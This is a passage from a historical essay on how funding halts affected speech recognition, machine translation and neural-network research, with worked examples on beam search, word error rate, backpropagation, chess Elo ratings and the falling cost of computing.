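Neither Hutchins nor Slocum counts how many pre-1966 researchers came back, so the share of returning staff is unknown. Toma's career and the Brigham Young case show that people could stay in the field by moving into companies. The Pan American Health Organization also hired consultants from Georgetown when it began its system in 1975, more than ten years after the university's project lost its funding. But, as at Edinburgh, the people who stayed in the field are the easiest to trace.

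### Pierce's attack on speech recognition

In 1969 Pierce turned to speech recognition in "Whither Speech Recognition?", a letter to the Journal of the Acoustical Society of America. He wrote in the abstract, reproduced by IEEE (2021), that general-purpose recognition seemed far away and that special-purpose recognition was severely limited.

Pierce mainly argued that listeners hear only part of what someone says and guess the rest. Furui (2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, summarises one of Pierce's examples, in which a native English speaker on a noisy train can follow a conversation that a foreigner fluent in English cannot. Pierce concluded that a machine able to transcribe any speech would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. He also accused the field of deception and of wasting money.

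Bell Laboratories stopped its speech recognition research and, according to Furui, resumed it several years later, when the Japanese telephone company NTT sent over a researcher named Itakura. The restart therefore relied on someone whose own employer had not stopped working on speech.

Pierce had less immediate influence on ARPA, which began its largest speech programme only two years after his letter. Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, blames the later "funding winter" in speech and language on ALPAC and the letter. His account fits machine translation better than speech, because ARPA spent heavily on speech from 1971 to 1976. If Pierce's criticism affected ARPA's decision to stop, the effect came after a long delay.

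### Speech Understanding Research, 1971–1976

Lawrence Roberts, who directed ARPA's computing office, started the Speech Understanding Research programme against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the National Research Council's history of computing, gives the programme's budget as $3 million a year for five years. Without adjusting for inflation, the $15 million total was more than Hutchins estimates the government spent on American machine translation research in the decade before ALPAC.

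Roberts first asked for a system that could handle 10,000 words from any speaker, in real time and with background noise, within three years. His advisers said this was impossible but thought an easier version might take five years. The table compares the two versions, using the chapter and Science Applications, Inc.'s *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975).

| | Roberts's request | Agreed goal |
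|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 10,000 words | 1,000 words |
| Speakers | Anyone | A limited number |
| Conditions | Background noise | A quiet room |
| Subject matter | No stated limit | Restricted |
| Time allowed | 3 years | 5 years |

Early experiments had persuaded the contractors that knowledge of language could make up for unclear sounds. Researchers asked people to read spectrograms, pictures of how the frequencies in speech change over time. Without help from grammar or meaning, the readers made errors on about 25% of the sounds, even though they could list several possibilities. Then a computer gave them the vocabulary words that matched their partial descriptions, and by choosing the ones that made sense together, they identified 96% of the words. Pierce had made a similar point about guessing but saw it as a reason for pessimism.

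The main contractors were Carnegie Mellon, the Stanford Research Institute, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and two companies, System Development Corporation and Bolt, Beranek and Newman. Carnegie Mellon's Harpy came closest to the goals and may have exceeded them. It used beam search, which keeps only the most promising partial interpretations at each step. With a 1,000-word vocabulary there are 1,000^5, or a million billion, possible five-word sequences. A program that kept the best 100 candidates after each word would consider 1,000 + 4 × (100 × 1,000), or about 400,000 possibilities. Grammar rules reduce both numbers, but beam search still makes the problem far smaller. However, it can discard the correct sentence early if the first words are unclear.

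The programme ended in 1976 in a dispute over whether it had succeeded. ARPA and its contractors had not settled the details of the tests at the start. These details matter because a vocabulary limit alone does not determine how hard a task is. Recognising speech is much easier if the permitted grammar allows only ten words at each point in a sentence than if it allows 500, even with the same total vocabulary. Some of the agency's managers believed the programme had missed its goals, and the agency did not fund the planned five-year continuation.

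Money was already a problem before the final tests. In November 1975 the programme's manager, Major Carlstrom, told a workshop that funding was "reaching a very strained point" and that the agency would probably struggle to maintain it after the programme ended. The disputed results only partly explain the halt. The Navy, the Air Force, the National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration all described their own speech projects at the same workshop, so the end of DARPA's programme probably did not end all government research on speech.

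### IBM's statistical approach

IBM had its own reason to continue in the 1970s, as it was looking for new uses for its powerful mainframe computers, which faced competition from smaller machines. Communications of the ACM describes how a group under Fred Jelinek gave up on writing linguistic rules and instead trained a statistical model on large amounts of text.

The group used a hidden Markov model, which treats the spoken words as hidden causes of the sounds it receives. In a simplified version, the program multiplies two probabilities for each candidate word. One measures how well the word fits the sound, and the other how often the word follows the one before. Suppose that, after "boiling", a noisy sound fits "walker" slightly better than "water":

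- "water": 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06
- "walker": 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0004

The program outputs "water" because that word often follows "boiling" in its training text, so it needs no facts about kettles. Pierce was right that sound alone would not be enough, but word counts replaced much of the understanding he thought a machine would need.

The counts required far more text than was easily available in electronic form. IBM's largest source was about 100 million words of legal documents, which it had transcribed for its defence in an antitrust case. By 1984 its system could reliably transcribe speech using a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe took all night to process each sentence. Few sponsors would have been patient enough to fund a system that slow. IBM could wait, and faster computers would help its main business anyway.

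The underlying idea came from outside IBM. Speech Technology's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research* traces hidden Markov models to government-sponsored work on codes in the 1960s. James and Janet Baker used them in a speech system called Dragon in 1974, according to the Computer History Museum's *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More*. So the statistical approach to speech was already available while ARPA's programme was running.

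### DARPA's return and the scored tests

DARPA resumed large-scale funding of speech recognition in 1984, as part of Strategic Computing, eight years after the earlier programme ended. Church credits the restart to Charles Wayne, whose main innovation was to organise research around evaluation. Several teams worked on the same task with shared data, and the agency scored their systems the same way.

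The usual score was the word error rate, which compares a program's transcript with a correct one:

(wrong words + missing words + added words) / words in the correct transcript

If a speaker says 200 words and the program gets 12 wrong, misses 5 and adds 3, its error rate is 20 / 200, or 10%. Anyone with the recordings and correct transcripts can repeat the calculation. A manager could follow progress from year to year without relying on a contractor's demonstration, and a team with an unfashionable method could show that it worked. Pierce had complained that speech research relied on glamour and deceit, and Church presents the scored tests as an answer to that complaint.

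In 1987, three years after funding resumed, Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx system could recognise speech from people whose voices it had not trained on. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* describes it as the first system to demonstrate this ability, and reports that beam search, the technique Harpy had used, remained in wide use for decades. So the restarted research kept Harpy's search technique, combined it with statistical models, and relied much less on hand-written linguistic knowledge.

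No source gives the share of the 1976 programme's staff who worked on the new one. Carnegie Mellon clearly kept its ability to do speech research. Veterans of its team and of IBM's later produced Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a dictation program for personal computers, so some experienced people were still working on speech in the 1990s. The other contractors' records might show heavier losses.

Scored tests also had limits. A low error rate on recordings of people reading aloud is weak evidence of how well a system will work in a noisy office, and researchers have an incentive to work on whatever the test measures. Good scores did not secure permanent support either. DARPA's speech funding declined again in the late 1990s, according to Speech Technology.

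### Statistics comes to translation

In the late 1980s IBM applied the same approach to translation. Its Candide system learned from Canadian parliamentary debates, which exist in both English and French. The program first matched sentences and words across the two versions, then estimated how likely each English word was to correspond to each French one. If "house" appeared in 1,000 matched sentences and lined up with "maison" in 300 and "chambre" in 600, the program would rate "chambre" as the more likely translation. That would usually be right in parliamentary debates, where "house" often means the House of Commons, but wrong in text about homes.

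IBM's Candide used almost no linguistic rules. Hutchins reports that nearly half of its phrase translations matched the official translation exactly, gave the same meaning in slightly different words, or were acceptable alternatives. These results surprised most researchers. By then companies were already selling translation systems in several countries, so IBM changed the direction of a field that had partly recovered on its own. Its team came to translation from speech recognition, so the most influential American restart did not depend on bringing back the researchers of the 1960s.

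In 1949, before IBM's team existed, the mathematician Warren Weaver suggested using statistics and code-breaking methods for translation. Researchers at the RAND Corporation later used statistics to analyse a large collection of Russian physics texts. IBM had much more text and much faster computers.

### Did the halts clear out a failing approach?

Supporters of a halt could argue that both fields were stuck and that cutting their funding made room for something better. Troike (1976), in *The Future of MT*, called the post-ALPAC cuts "timely" because the existing programmes had largely exhausted the possibilities open to them at the time. Communications of the ACM published a similar argument about AI after the 1980s, that a loss of faith in the dominant methods left room for new ones.

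The dates do not support this argument well. Linguistic rules dominated translation research until about 1989, 23 years after the ALPAC report, so the cuts did not displace them. European and Japanese groups had more public support than American ones in those years and also relied mostly on rules, so continued funding did not bring an earlier shift away from them either. However, cutbacks abroad after ALPAC weaken this comparison.

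A general cut also affects good and bad methods alike. Sponsors who withdrew from machine translation after 1966 stopped funding statistical work as well as hand-written rules. In speech recognition, both Dragon and IBM's research began before DARPA stopped its funding, so neither needed the halt to get started. The successful approach grew in a company laboratory whose funding had continued.

The gap may still have delayed speech recognition by less than eight years. IBM needed a mainframe overnight for one sentence in 1984, so a university group with the same idea in 1977 would have struggled to test it at all. Some of the delay came from slow computers and a shortage of electronic text, and DARPA could not have fixed either quickly.

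The halts more plausibly improved the terms of funding. After two embarrassing endings, sponsors had good reason to insist on fair tests, and scored comparisons made it easier to drop methods that did not work. But sponsors could have demanded such tests without halting the research. ALPAC's first recommendation in 1966 was for research on practical ways to evaluate translations, and DARPA could have offered its speech contractors a second programme with agreed tests in 1976.

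Other groups had also continued to advance speech recognition while DARPA was away from it. If the 1976 halt had applied to every laboratory, including IBM's, DARPA would probably have restarted in 1984 with Harpy, faster computers and a few papers on hidden Markov models. Sphinx might then have taken much longer than three years.

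## What knowledge survived: textbooks, software and neural networks

Speech researchers could restart in 1984 partly because other laboratories had preserved useful methods. A field needs published ideas, working software and practical skill to resume work, and some of these lasted better than others. To use a published idea, a researcher needs a library and a reason to take the idea seriously. To use software, a researcher also needs a machine that can run it.

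### Textbooks and model curricula

The ideas of symbolic AI survived best, because universities were advised to teach more of them during both downturns. Communications of the ACM traces this increase through recommendations for computer science degrees, most of them from the ACM.

| Year | Place of AI in the recommendations |
|---|---|
| 1968 | One advanced elective among 22 courses, for master's students and undergraduates concentrating on theory |
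| 1978 | An elective on knowledge representation, search and system architecture; Lisp in the core course on data structures |
| 1988 | One of nine core areas, together with robotics |
| 1991 | One of ten subject areas for all students, with nine lecture hours |

In 1968 the ACM called the AI course "essentially descriptive" and suggested teaching it as a survey of individual programs. By 1978, five years after Lighthill's report, the ACM thought AI had basic concepts to teach. Its 1991 curriculum, which came four years after the expert-systems market collapsed, gave AI as many lecture hours as databases.

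Departments did not have to follow these recommendations, and MIT and Stanford probably designed their own courses. Committees also work slowly, so the 1991 curriculum may reflect the enthusiasm of the 1980s. But a required course gives a department a reason to employ someone who knows the subject, even when research grants are scarce.

Seven AI textbooks appeared between 1971 and 1977. An updated edition of the most widely adopted one, by Patrick Winston of MIT, was still in use at Manchester 15 years later. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig published *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* in 1995, when conference attendance was still falling, and it quickly became the standard undergraduate text.

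However, textbooks preserved only what their authors thought worth teaching. All eight authors of the seven early books had degrees from MIT or Stanford, and three had done their doctorates under Marvin Minsky, a leading critic of neural networks. Winston's book never mentioned neural networks. Elaine Rich dismissed them in two sentences of her 1983 textbook, saying that no attempt to build a learning program from a random network had succeeded. A student who relied on these books would have learned a lot about symbolic AI but almost nothing about neural networks, its main rival.

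### Rules inside other software

Rule-based programming survived the bust by spreading into other products. DEC's XCON ran on OPS5, which applies rules by forward chaining. OPS5 compares each rule's conditions with the facts it has, applies a rule that matches, adds the result to the facts and repeats. For example, a configuration rule might add a cable to any order that includes a disk drive without one.

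According to Senator, Inference Corporation based its ART shell on OPS5's design, and ART influenced CLIPS, a rule-based tool that NASA developed in the mid-1980s. Rule processing also entered databases such as Oracle's. IntelliCorp converted its KEE shell to run on personal computers. Rules also became central to network security, according to Communications of the ACM.

The rules did not last as long as the software that ran them. XCON's rules needed constant revision and applied only to DEC's computers, so they would have been of little use to anyone else. Cyc, a project to write down everyday knowledge in a form computers can use, lasted longer. An industrial consortium funded it from the 1980s until a private company took over in 1994, when the consortium began to fall apart. The collection has since grown to about 30 million rules.

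These cases are weak evidence about restarting after a gap, such as reviving a program that nobody has run for decades. NASA developed CLIPS while Inference was still selling ART, so NASA's programmers could study a working product. Cyc always had an owner willing to maintain it.

### Reviving ELIZA and the Logic Theorist

A program could stay famous without an accurate record of how it behaved. For decades, AI textbooks printed extracts from SHRDLU's conversation about toy blocks. Winograd, who wrote the program, later said that it had never worked reliably, even within its tiny world, but readers could not have learned this from the printed dialogue.

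Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, which he wrote at MIT in the 1960s, was even better known. It imitated conversation by finding keywords in what the user typed and rearranging the user's words into a reply. Weizenbaum's 1966 article explained the method and included the rules for ELIZA's most famous character, a psychotherapist, but not the program's code. Bernie Cosell, a programmer at Bolt, Beranek and Newman, read the article and wrote a close imitation in Lisp. His version spread over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, while the original ran on a computer that never joined the network. In 1977 a magazine published a short BASIC version for home computers, and that version led to hundreds more.

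Copies of ELIZA displaced the original so completely that people came to believe, mistakenly, that Weizenbaum had written it in Lisp. *ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane, Hay and colleagues, 2025) reports that nobody had seen his code for at least 50 years until 2021, when Jeff Shrager, who had written the BASIC version, and the MIT archivist Myles Crowley found a printout among Weizenbaum's papers.

Getting the printout to run took several steps:

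- The team needed a 1960s IBM computer and its operating system. Enthusiasts had already written an emulator, which is software that imitates old hardware, and had restored the operating system in the early 2000s.
- Text-recognition software could not read the faded printout well, so two team members typed in most of the roughly 2,600 lines by hand.
- Several functions were missing. The team found no documentation for one of them, worked out from the surrounding code that it sorted characters into 14 categories, and wrote a replacement.
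- The finished program had too many parts for the system's standard loader, so the team compiled a larger loader from old source tapes.
- ELIZA then crashed after the first sentence a user typed, until the team found a single missing character.

The program held a conversation again on 21 December 2024, with 96% of its code unchanged from the printout. It reproduced the dialogue in Weizenbaum's article almost exactly. The team also recovered a "teaching" mode, mentioned in one sentence of the article, that let users add rules during a conversation. They found that the program crashes if a user types a number. But the printout lacks some features that the article describes, so the exact version Weizenbaum wrote about is still missing.

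Allen Newell and Herbert Simon published the code for the Logic Theorist, which some people regard as the first AI program, in 1956. But according to *Executable Archaeology* (Moews and Shrager, 2026), its programming language, IPL, has been almost extinct since the early 1970s. The 1956 version had also never run on a computer. Its inventors tested it by having people, including Simon's wife and children, carry out the instructions by hand.

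David Moews wrote software to run the 1956 code, supplied operations that its authors had left undefined, and fixed a routine that looped forever. The program then proved 40 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on logic. Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw had reported 38 for their 1957 version. The new result does not confirm or refute the old one, because the two versions differ and the 1957 paper apparently did not state the program's limits on time and memory.

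A later version of the Logic Theorist, from 1963, depended on behaviour that the manual for its programming language did not describe. The program would fail unless one list-copying function returned a particular kind of result when given an empty input. Moews and Shrager could discover this only by running the code and comparing their software with an older implementation.

Both restorations relied on people with rare skills. One member of the ELIZA team had written several versions of the list-processing software that Weizenbaum used, and another had spent years studying the program. Without them, the printout might have been much less useful.

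Losing the original programs did little harm to research. Cosell needed only Weizenbaum's article to write a similar program, and another programmer had rewritten the Logic Theorist in Lisp by 1968. A good description is enough to recreate a small program, though the copy may behave differently in some details. A description would help much less with a large system whose behaviour depends on hundreds of undocumented choices.

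### Why neural networks lost support

Neural networks are a harder test of whether knowledge survives, because most AI researchers stopped teaching or funding them. The fullest account is *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), an Edinburgh doctoral thesis based partly on interviews with the people involved.

In the simplest network, an output unit multiplies each input by a connection strength, or weight, and adds the results. It switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. With two inputs, weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5, the unit switches on only when both inputs are on. But no weights will make it switch on when exactly one input is on. If the weights are a and b and the threshold is t, the unit would have to meet these conditions:

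- Neither input on, unit off: 0 ≤ t
- Either input on alone, unit on: a > t and b > t
- Both inputs on, unit off: a + b ≤ t

The second condition means that a + b is greater than 2t. Since t cannot be negative, a + b must also be greater than t, which contradicts the third condition.

Adding a layer of "hidden" units between the inputs and the output removes this limit. A hidden unit can detect that both inputs are on and suppress the output. These networks were difficult to train because training requires working out which hidden units were responsible for a wrong output, and nobody in the early 1960s had a reliable rule for doing so.

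Researchers knew about this problem years before it became famous. A 1961 review by J. K. Hawkins used the same two-input example. In 1962 Frank Rosenblatt of Cornell, who invented a network called the perceptron, listed the training of deeper layers among 15 unsolved problems. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford tried to train networks with several layers, failed, and had largely moved to other work by the late 1960s.

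Rosenblatt also had funding problems. The US Office of Naval Research gave grants of about $40,000–50,000, while ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. Marvin Denicoff, a former official at the naval office, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums well before his critics published their book. Another former official doubted that a bigger machine would have achieved much with the electronics of the time.

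*Perceptrons* (1969), by Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT, proved that networks with one layer of adjustable weights had serious limits. It offered only a pessimistic "intuitive judgement" about networks with more layers. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block objected in a 1970 review that the abilities of such networks were still mostly unexplored, but many readers took the book as a case against the whole approach. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

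Minsky later said that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons and "our book put a stop to those". He probably gave the book too much credit, since Widrow's group and another at the Stanford Research Institute had already given up. The book more likely discouraged newcomers. In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) examines how people remembered the debate. He attributes the official view, that researchers had to abandon neural networks, to the rise of symbolic AI as an established field with its own money and authority.

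### Survival outside AI

Neural networks disappeared from most computer science departments, but in the 1970s small numbers of people in Europe, the United States and Japan continued to work on them, mostly as part of neuroscience or psychology. Christoph von der Malsburg and David Willshaw, for example, studied how nerve connections could organise themselves into maps. In the early 1980s Teuvo Kohonen in Finland built on their work to develop a new learning method.

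Engineers kept another part of the knowledge in everyday use. Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff had invented a learning rule that changes each weight in proportion to the error and to the input on that connection. Widrow found that the rule worked well in radio antennas, which could adjust themselves to suppress a jamming signal. Bell Laboratories used similar methods in modems and in devices that remove echoes from telephone calls. According to Olazaran, adaptive filters let a modem send four times as much data over the same line.

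Hoff left neural network research for Intel, where he became known as the inventor of the microprocessor. The technology he helped create later made neural networks easier to use.

Researchers in different fields often lost touch with one another. In 1986 Widrow attended a conference on neural networks at Snowbird, Utah, where a speaker mentioned a result Widrow had obtained in 1963. Nobody in the room recognised him, so he raised his hand and introduced himself. The new researchers had his published results but had not been in contact with Widrow, who could tell them what else he had tried.

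### The repeated discovery of backpropagation

The missing training rule was backpropagation, a method for calculating how much each weight contributed to an error. The network first processes an example and produces an output. The program compares this with the correct answer, which gives an error signal for each output unit. It then sends the signals backwards through the connections. For a hidden unit, the calculation is:

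error signal = output × (1 − output) × sum of (weight to each output unit × that unit's error signal)

Suppose a hidden unit has an output of 0.5 and connects to two output units with weights of 0.6 and −0.2. If their error signals are 0.3 and 0.1, the hidden unit's error signal is:

0.5 × 0.5 × (0.6 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.04

For each incoming connection, the program multiplies this number by the connection's input and by a small constant, then changes the connection's weight by the result. After many examples, the total error usually falls, although the network can get stuck at a point where no small change to the weights reduces the error.

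The factor output × (1 − output) measures how sharply the unit responds to a small change in its input. Early researchers had mostly used units that jumped from off to on, which made this calculation impossible. Replacing the jump with a smooth curve solved the problem. The rest of the method extended Widrow and Hoff's rule to hidden units.

Several people arrived at some form of backpropagation. The table follows Olazaran's account.

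| Date | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | Frank Rosenblatt | Described a "back-propagating" correction, but had no quantitative theory of how well it would work |
| 1969 | Arthur Bryson and Yu-Chi Ho | Presented a mathematically similar method in control theory, the study of how to steer machines and processes |
| 1971–1974 | Paul Werbos | Developed an equivalent method at Harvard and suggested using it for neural networks |
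| 1985 | David Parker in the United States and Yann LeCun in France | Developed similar methods for neural networks |
| 1986 | David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams | Published the version that other researchers adopted |

Some of these similarities are clear only in hindsight. A control engineer reading Bryson and Ho in 1969 had no particular reason to think of neural networks. Werbos did make the connection, so his case is the best evidence that the winter wasted knowledge.

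Werbos told Olazaran that he took his idea to Minsky in 1970 or 1971 and explained that it could overcome the limits described in *Perceptrons*, but Minsky was not interested. His Harvard committee also doubted that the work was enough for a doctorate. The political scientist Karl Deutsch suggested applying the method to political forecasting, and Werbos did so in his 1974 thesis. In 1981 he proposed a neural-network project to an official at an MIT research centre and, by his account, failed again. Werbos believes his idea reached Rumelhart's group by word of mouth. Rumelhart firmly denied this and said he had not heard of Werbos until well after publishing.

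Minsky remembered the meeting and defended his judgement. He told Olazaran that the method learned slowly, typically needing 100,000 repetitions, and that computers in 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive for it. Papert disagreed about the hardware, writing in 1988 that the new demonstrations ran on small computers and "could have been done in 1970 with ease".

Both men had a stake in the answer, since Minsky was explaining why he had turned down an important idea and Papert was arguing that the new results were minor. Papert's claim is plausible for the first demonstrations, which were tiny, while Minsky's doubts apply better to practical uses, which needed far more computation.

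### From the 1986 paper to AlexNet

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams announced their results in *Nature* in 1986, and researchers quickly moved into the field. A study cited by Olazaran estimated that the neural-network community grew from 200 people to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. The expert-systems market collapsed during the same period.

Most newcomers had to learn the subject from scratch. In a 1990 survey of 700 neural-network researchers, 75% had entered the field since 1984. About 34% came from electrical engineering, 19% from physical science and 18% from computer science. Only about 5% gave neural networks as their original discipline. The field could grow without a large reserve of experienced researchers because people from neighbouring subjects already knew the necessary mathematics.

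Funders were more cautious. A DARPA study proposed spending $390 million on neural networks over eight years, or about $49 million a year, but the agency approved $33 million for 28 months, or about $14 million a year.

Useful products also took time. Bell Laboratories began working on handwritten digits in the mid-1980s, using examples from the US Postal Service, which wanted to read ZIP codes automatically. LeCun and Yoshua Bengio helped create the resulting system, which the company NCR built into its cheque-reading machines in 1996, as Communications of the ACM recounts. Besides backpropagation, the system needed convolutional networks, which LeCun had invented and which learn to recognise important features of an image with less human guidance.

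Interest fell again after the mid-1990s. Hinton had moved from Carnegie Mellon to the University of Toronto, partly because he opposed American computer scientists' work on missile defence, and he made Canada a centre of the research. Other groups worked in Montreal, New York and Lugano, Switzerland. In 2009 Hinton started a summer project at Microsoft. Within months, he and two graduate students matched a speech-transcription system that the company had worked on for more than a decade.

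In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a network called AlexNet in the ImageNet image-recognition competition. It easily beat the other entrants, including specialised programs that researchers had refined for years. AlexNet ran on graphics processors, which by then were a cheap way to do many calculations at once.

AlexNet came 43 years after *Perceptrons*. The field had no widely known method for training hidden units until 1986, 17 years into that period. The method was then public for 26 years before AlexNet, so lost knowledge cannot explain that part of the delay. Networks needed more data and cheaper computing than researchers had in 1986. Neglect probably contributed too, since three people at Microsoft made so much progress in one summer.

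### Durable knowledge or wasted years?

This history may show that useful knowledge is very hard to destroy. Parker, LeCun and Rumelhart's group apparently reached backpropagation independently within about two years of each other. If one had given up, the others would still have had it. The method depends on ordinary calculus, which universities kept teaching regardless of AI budgets. Widrow's learning rule survived because telephone companies used it.

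The other reading is that the field wasted years solving a problem someone had already solved. Werbos finished his thesis in 1974, 12 years before the *Nature* paper. A better-connected field could have saved at most those 12 years, and fewer if slow computers had held the work back. But 12 years is a long time, and Werbos had tried to tell one of the most influential people in AI.

The two readings are compatible, because the mathematics survived but for years did not reach the people who needed it. Cuts to AI funding were only part of the reason. Neural networks had lost support before the first downturn began, and symbolic AI researchers had little reason to revive a rival approach. A young researcher with Werbos's idea needed colleagues who wanted it to work and a sponsor willing to pay for a test, and preserving papers would not have provided either.

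The history of backpropagation also makes knowledge look more durable than it may have been. Historians can find forgotten versions of the method in old theses and control-theory papers because its later fame gave them a reason to look. If someone published an equally good idea in 1972 and nobody has rediscovered it, historians have no such reason to search for it.

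## Performance records: chess, solvers and computing power when money was short

Researchers can compare some programs' scores across decades to check whether AI's measured abilities stalled when its funding did. Chess ratings kept rising through both downturns, although the data for the 1970s are sparse. But no available series isolates the effect of the cuts, because chess had its own sponsors, most other records start too late, and computing became cheaper throughout.

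### Chess ratings across the downturns

Chess players and programs have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two ratings. For a player whose rating is d points higher than the opponent's:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 50 Elo points gives an expected score of 57%, and a lead of 200 gives 76%. Human ratings range from about 800 for a beginner to a record of 2,882.

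*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) collects results for chess programs from 1957 to 2019. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) compares several rating lists, including one that L. Stephen Coles published in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's. Two data points give a rough rate of improvement for the years around the first downturn. MacHack, which in 1967 became the first program to play in a tournament, had an official rating of about 1,523 and a best tournament performance of 1,820, according to ChessBase. The best programs of 1980 were rated about 2,000.

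| Period | Average gain per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–2019 | 37.6 points | Thompson and colleagues |
| 1960–1994 | About 40 points | Coles, as Grace reports |
| 1967–1980 | 14 to 37 points | MacHack's two figures against 2,000 in 1980 |
| 1985–2007 | About 50 points | Swedish rating list, as Grace reports |

The 1967–1980 range is too wide to show whether progress slowed after 1973. Earlier ratings are also weak evidence, because AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* found no transparent sources for them, and Coles's chart shows a machine rated above 1,000 in about 1950, before anyone had published a program that could play a full game.

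A short standstill would also be hard to see in the data Thompson and colleagues collected. They fitted a line relating ratings to computing power for 31 programs, and the typical program was about 180 points away from it, equal to almost five years of average progress. If chess programs had stopped improving from 1973 to 1976, their ratings would have ended up about 110 points lower, which is less than this scatter.

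The second downturn is better documented. The Swedish Chess Computer Association tests programs against each other in thousands of games on standard hardware. Its top rating rose fairly smoothly from 1985 to 2007, with no visible slowdown after the expert-systems market collapsed in 1987. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump in this list between 1984 and 2018 equal to ten or more years of normal progress. That test detects only sudden gains, so it would miss a few slow years. The list also begins only three years before the collapse, which leaves little earlier data to compare the later years with.

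### Who paid for chess

Chess is a poor test of how funding cuts affect AI research because its funding did not rise and fall with the rest of the field's. In *AI's Sudden Boil*, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, charted the computers that AI researchers used. From 1960 to 1990, the typical AI program had about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) of computing power. Computers became far cheaper, but researchers mostly got more machines rather than more powerful ones. Chess was the main exception. Computer companies lent their most powerful machines for it because of its prestige, and researchers built special hardware for it.

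Spending on chess hardware rose while the rest of AI was struggling. According to Thompson and colleagues, the cost of the leading systems peaked in 1996 and 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue played the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue used 480 specialised processors and could examine 200 million positions a second.

The cost of the leading systems then fell, while the Swedish ratings kept rising at about the same rate for another ten years. This suggests that chess programs could improve without increasingly expensive machines. It is weaker evidence about cuts to research, because programmers could keep working on chess after IBM stopped buying hardware for it.

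### Better programs or faster computers?

A chess program's rating may rise because of better programming or just a faster computer. Grace cites an estimate that a program needs about six times the speed to search one level of moves deeper, because of the combinatorial explosion Lighthill described. In the 1970s Ken Thompson played versions of his program BELLE against each other to measure how much the extra depth raised its rating. Each level added about 200 points between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000, and less above that.

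A tenfold increase in speed adds log 10 / log 6, or about 1.3 levels, which would raise a rating by about 257 points in that range. This is close to the 242 points that Thompson and colleagues found across the whole period. They also found that computing power explained 88% of the variation in ratings.

The 88% figure probably overstates hardware's contribution. Computers and search methods improved over the same decades, so it is hard to separate their effects by comparing programs. Grace estimates that hardware accounted for about half of the progress, though she calls the evidence very noisy.

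Running an old program on a new computer is a more direct test of how much progress came from hardware and how much from programming. The LessWrong post *benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* did this with versions of Stockfish from 2013 and 2021. Over those years a good home computer became about eight times faster. Giving the old version eight times the computing power closed 30–50% of the gap between the two versions, depending on the measure, and better programming accounted for the rest. The same test on programs from 1973 and 1980 would show much more about the first downturn than their ratings do.

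### What a fixed budget bought in 1987 and 1999

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist Nordhaus estimated how fast the inflation-adjusted cost of computing fell. His rates are logarithmic, so a rate of 36.3% means the cost is multiplied by e^(−0.363), or about 0.70, each year. The last column converts each rate into the extra computing that the same real budget would buy after ten years.

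| Period | Fall in cost per year (logarithmic) | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 91 times |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 70 times |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 38 times |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 9 times |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 1,700 times |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 440 times |

The first downturn therefore overlapped with the slowest improvement in computing since the Second World War, and the second with the fastest. If AI did progress more slowly in the late 1970s, hardware might be part of the reason. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown in computing, and the statistical evidence for it is much weaker than for the acceleration after 1985.

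Suppose a laboratory had the same computing budget, after inflation, in 1987 and 1999. On Nordhaus's figures, the gain is:

- 1987 to 1995: 8 × 0.743 = 5.944
- 1995 to 1999: 4 × 0.608 = 2.432
- Total: e^(5.944 + 2.432) = e^8.376, or about 4,300 times

A calculation that would have kept the laboratory's 1987 computer busy for a year would take about two hours in 1999.

Other estimates are lower. Nordhaus's own average rate of 57.5% for 1990–2002 would give a gain of about 1,000 times over 12 years. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing*, an early draft of his work shows a tenfold improvement every four years, which also gives 1,000 times. Another draft, *The Progress of Computing*, reports that the cost of an operation fell by 41% a year from 1987 to 1998 before adjusting for inflation. At that rate, the gain over 12 years is (1 / 0.59)^12, or about 560 times. The official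 price index for computers fell by only 15% a year, which gives a gain of seven times.

The official index is the least useful here because it was based on component prices and did not measure performance directly. A gain of several hundred to a few thousand times is more plausible and fits Moravec's chart, in which the power available to AI programs doubled every year after 1990 and reached 1,000 MIPS in 2000.

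Cheaper computing could explain most of the chess progress around the first downturn. In 1980, a fixed budget would have bought e^(8 × 0.363 + 5 × 0.216), or about 54, times as much computing as in 1967. If each extra level of search takes six times as much computing, that is 2.2 more levels, worth about 445 points. The gap between MacHack's official rating and the best programs of 1980 was 477 points. These figures are rough, and programmers certainly made improvements too, but ratings could have risen almost as much without better methods.

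### Solver and optimisation records

Some solver records separate the effects of programming and hardware better than the chess ratings do, but they begin later. The table shows the longest series in Grace, with Go for comparison.

| Task | Period | Recorded progress |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating magnetic materials | 1970–1995 | 1,000 times from hardware and a further 10 million times from better methods |
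| Factoring large numbers | 1970s to about 2010 | From about 20 digits to 222 |
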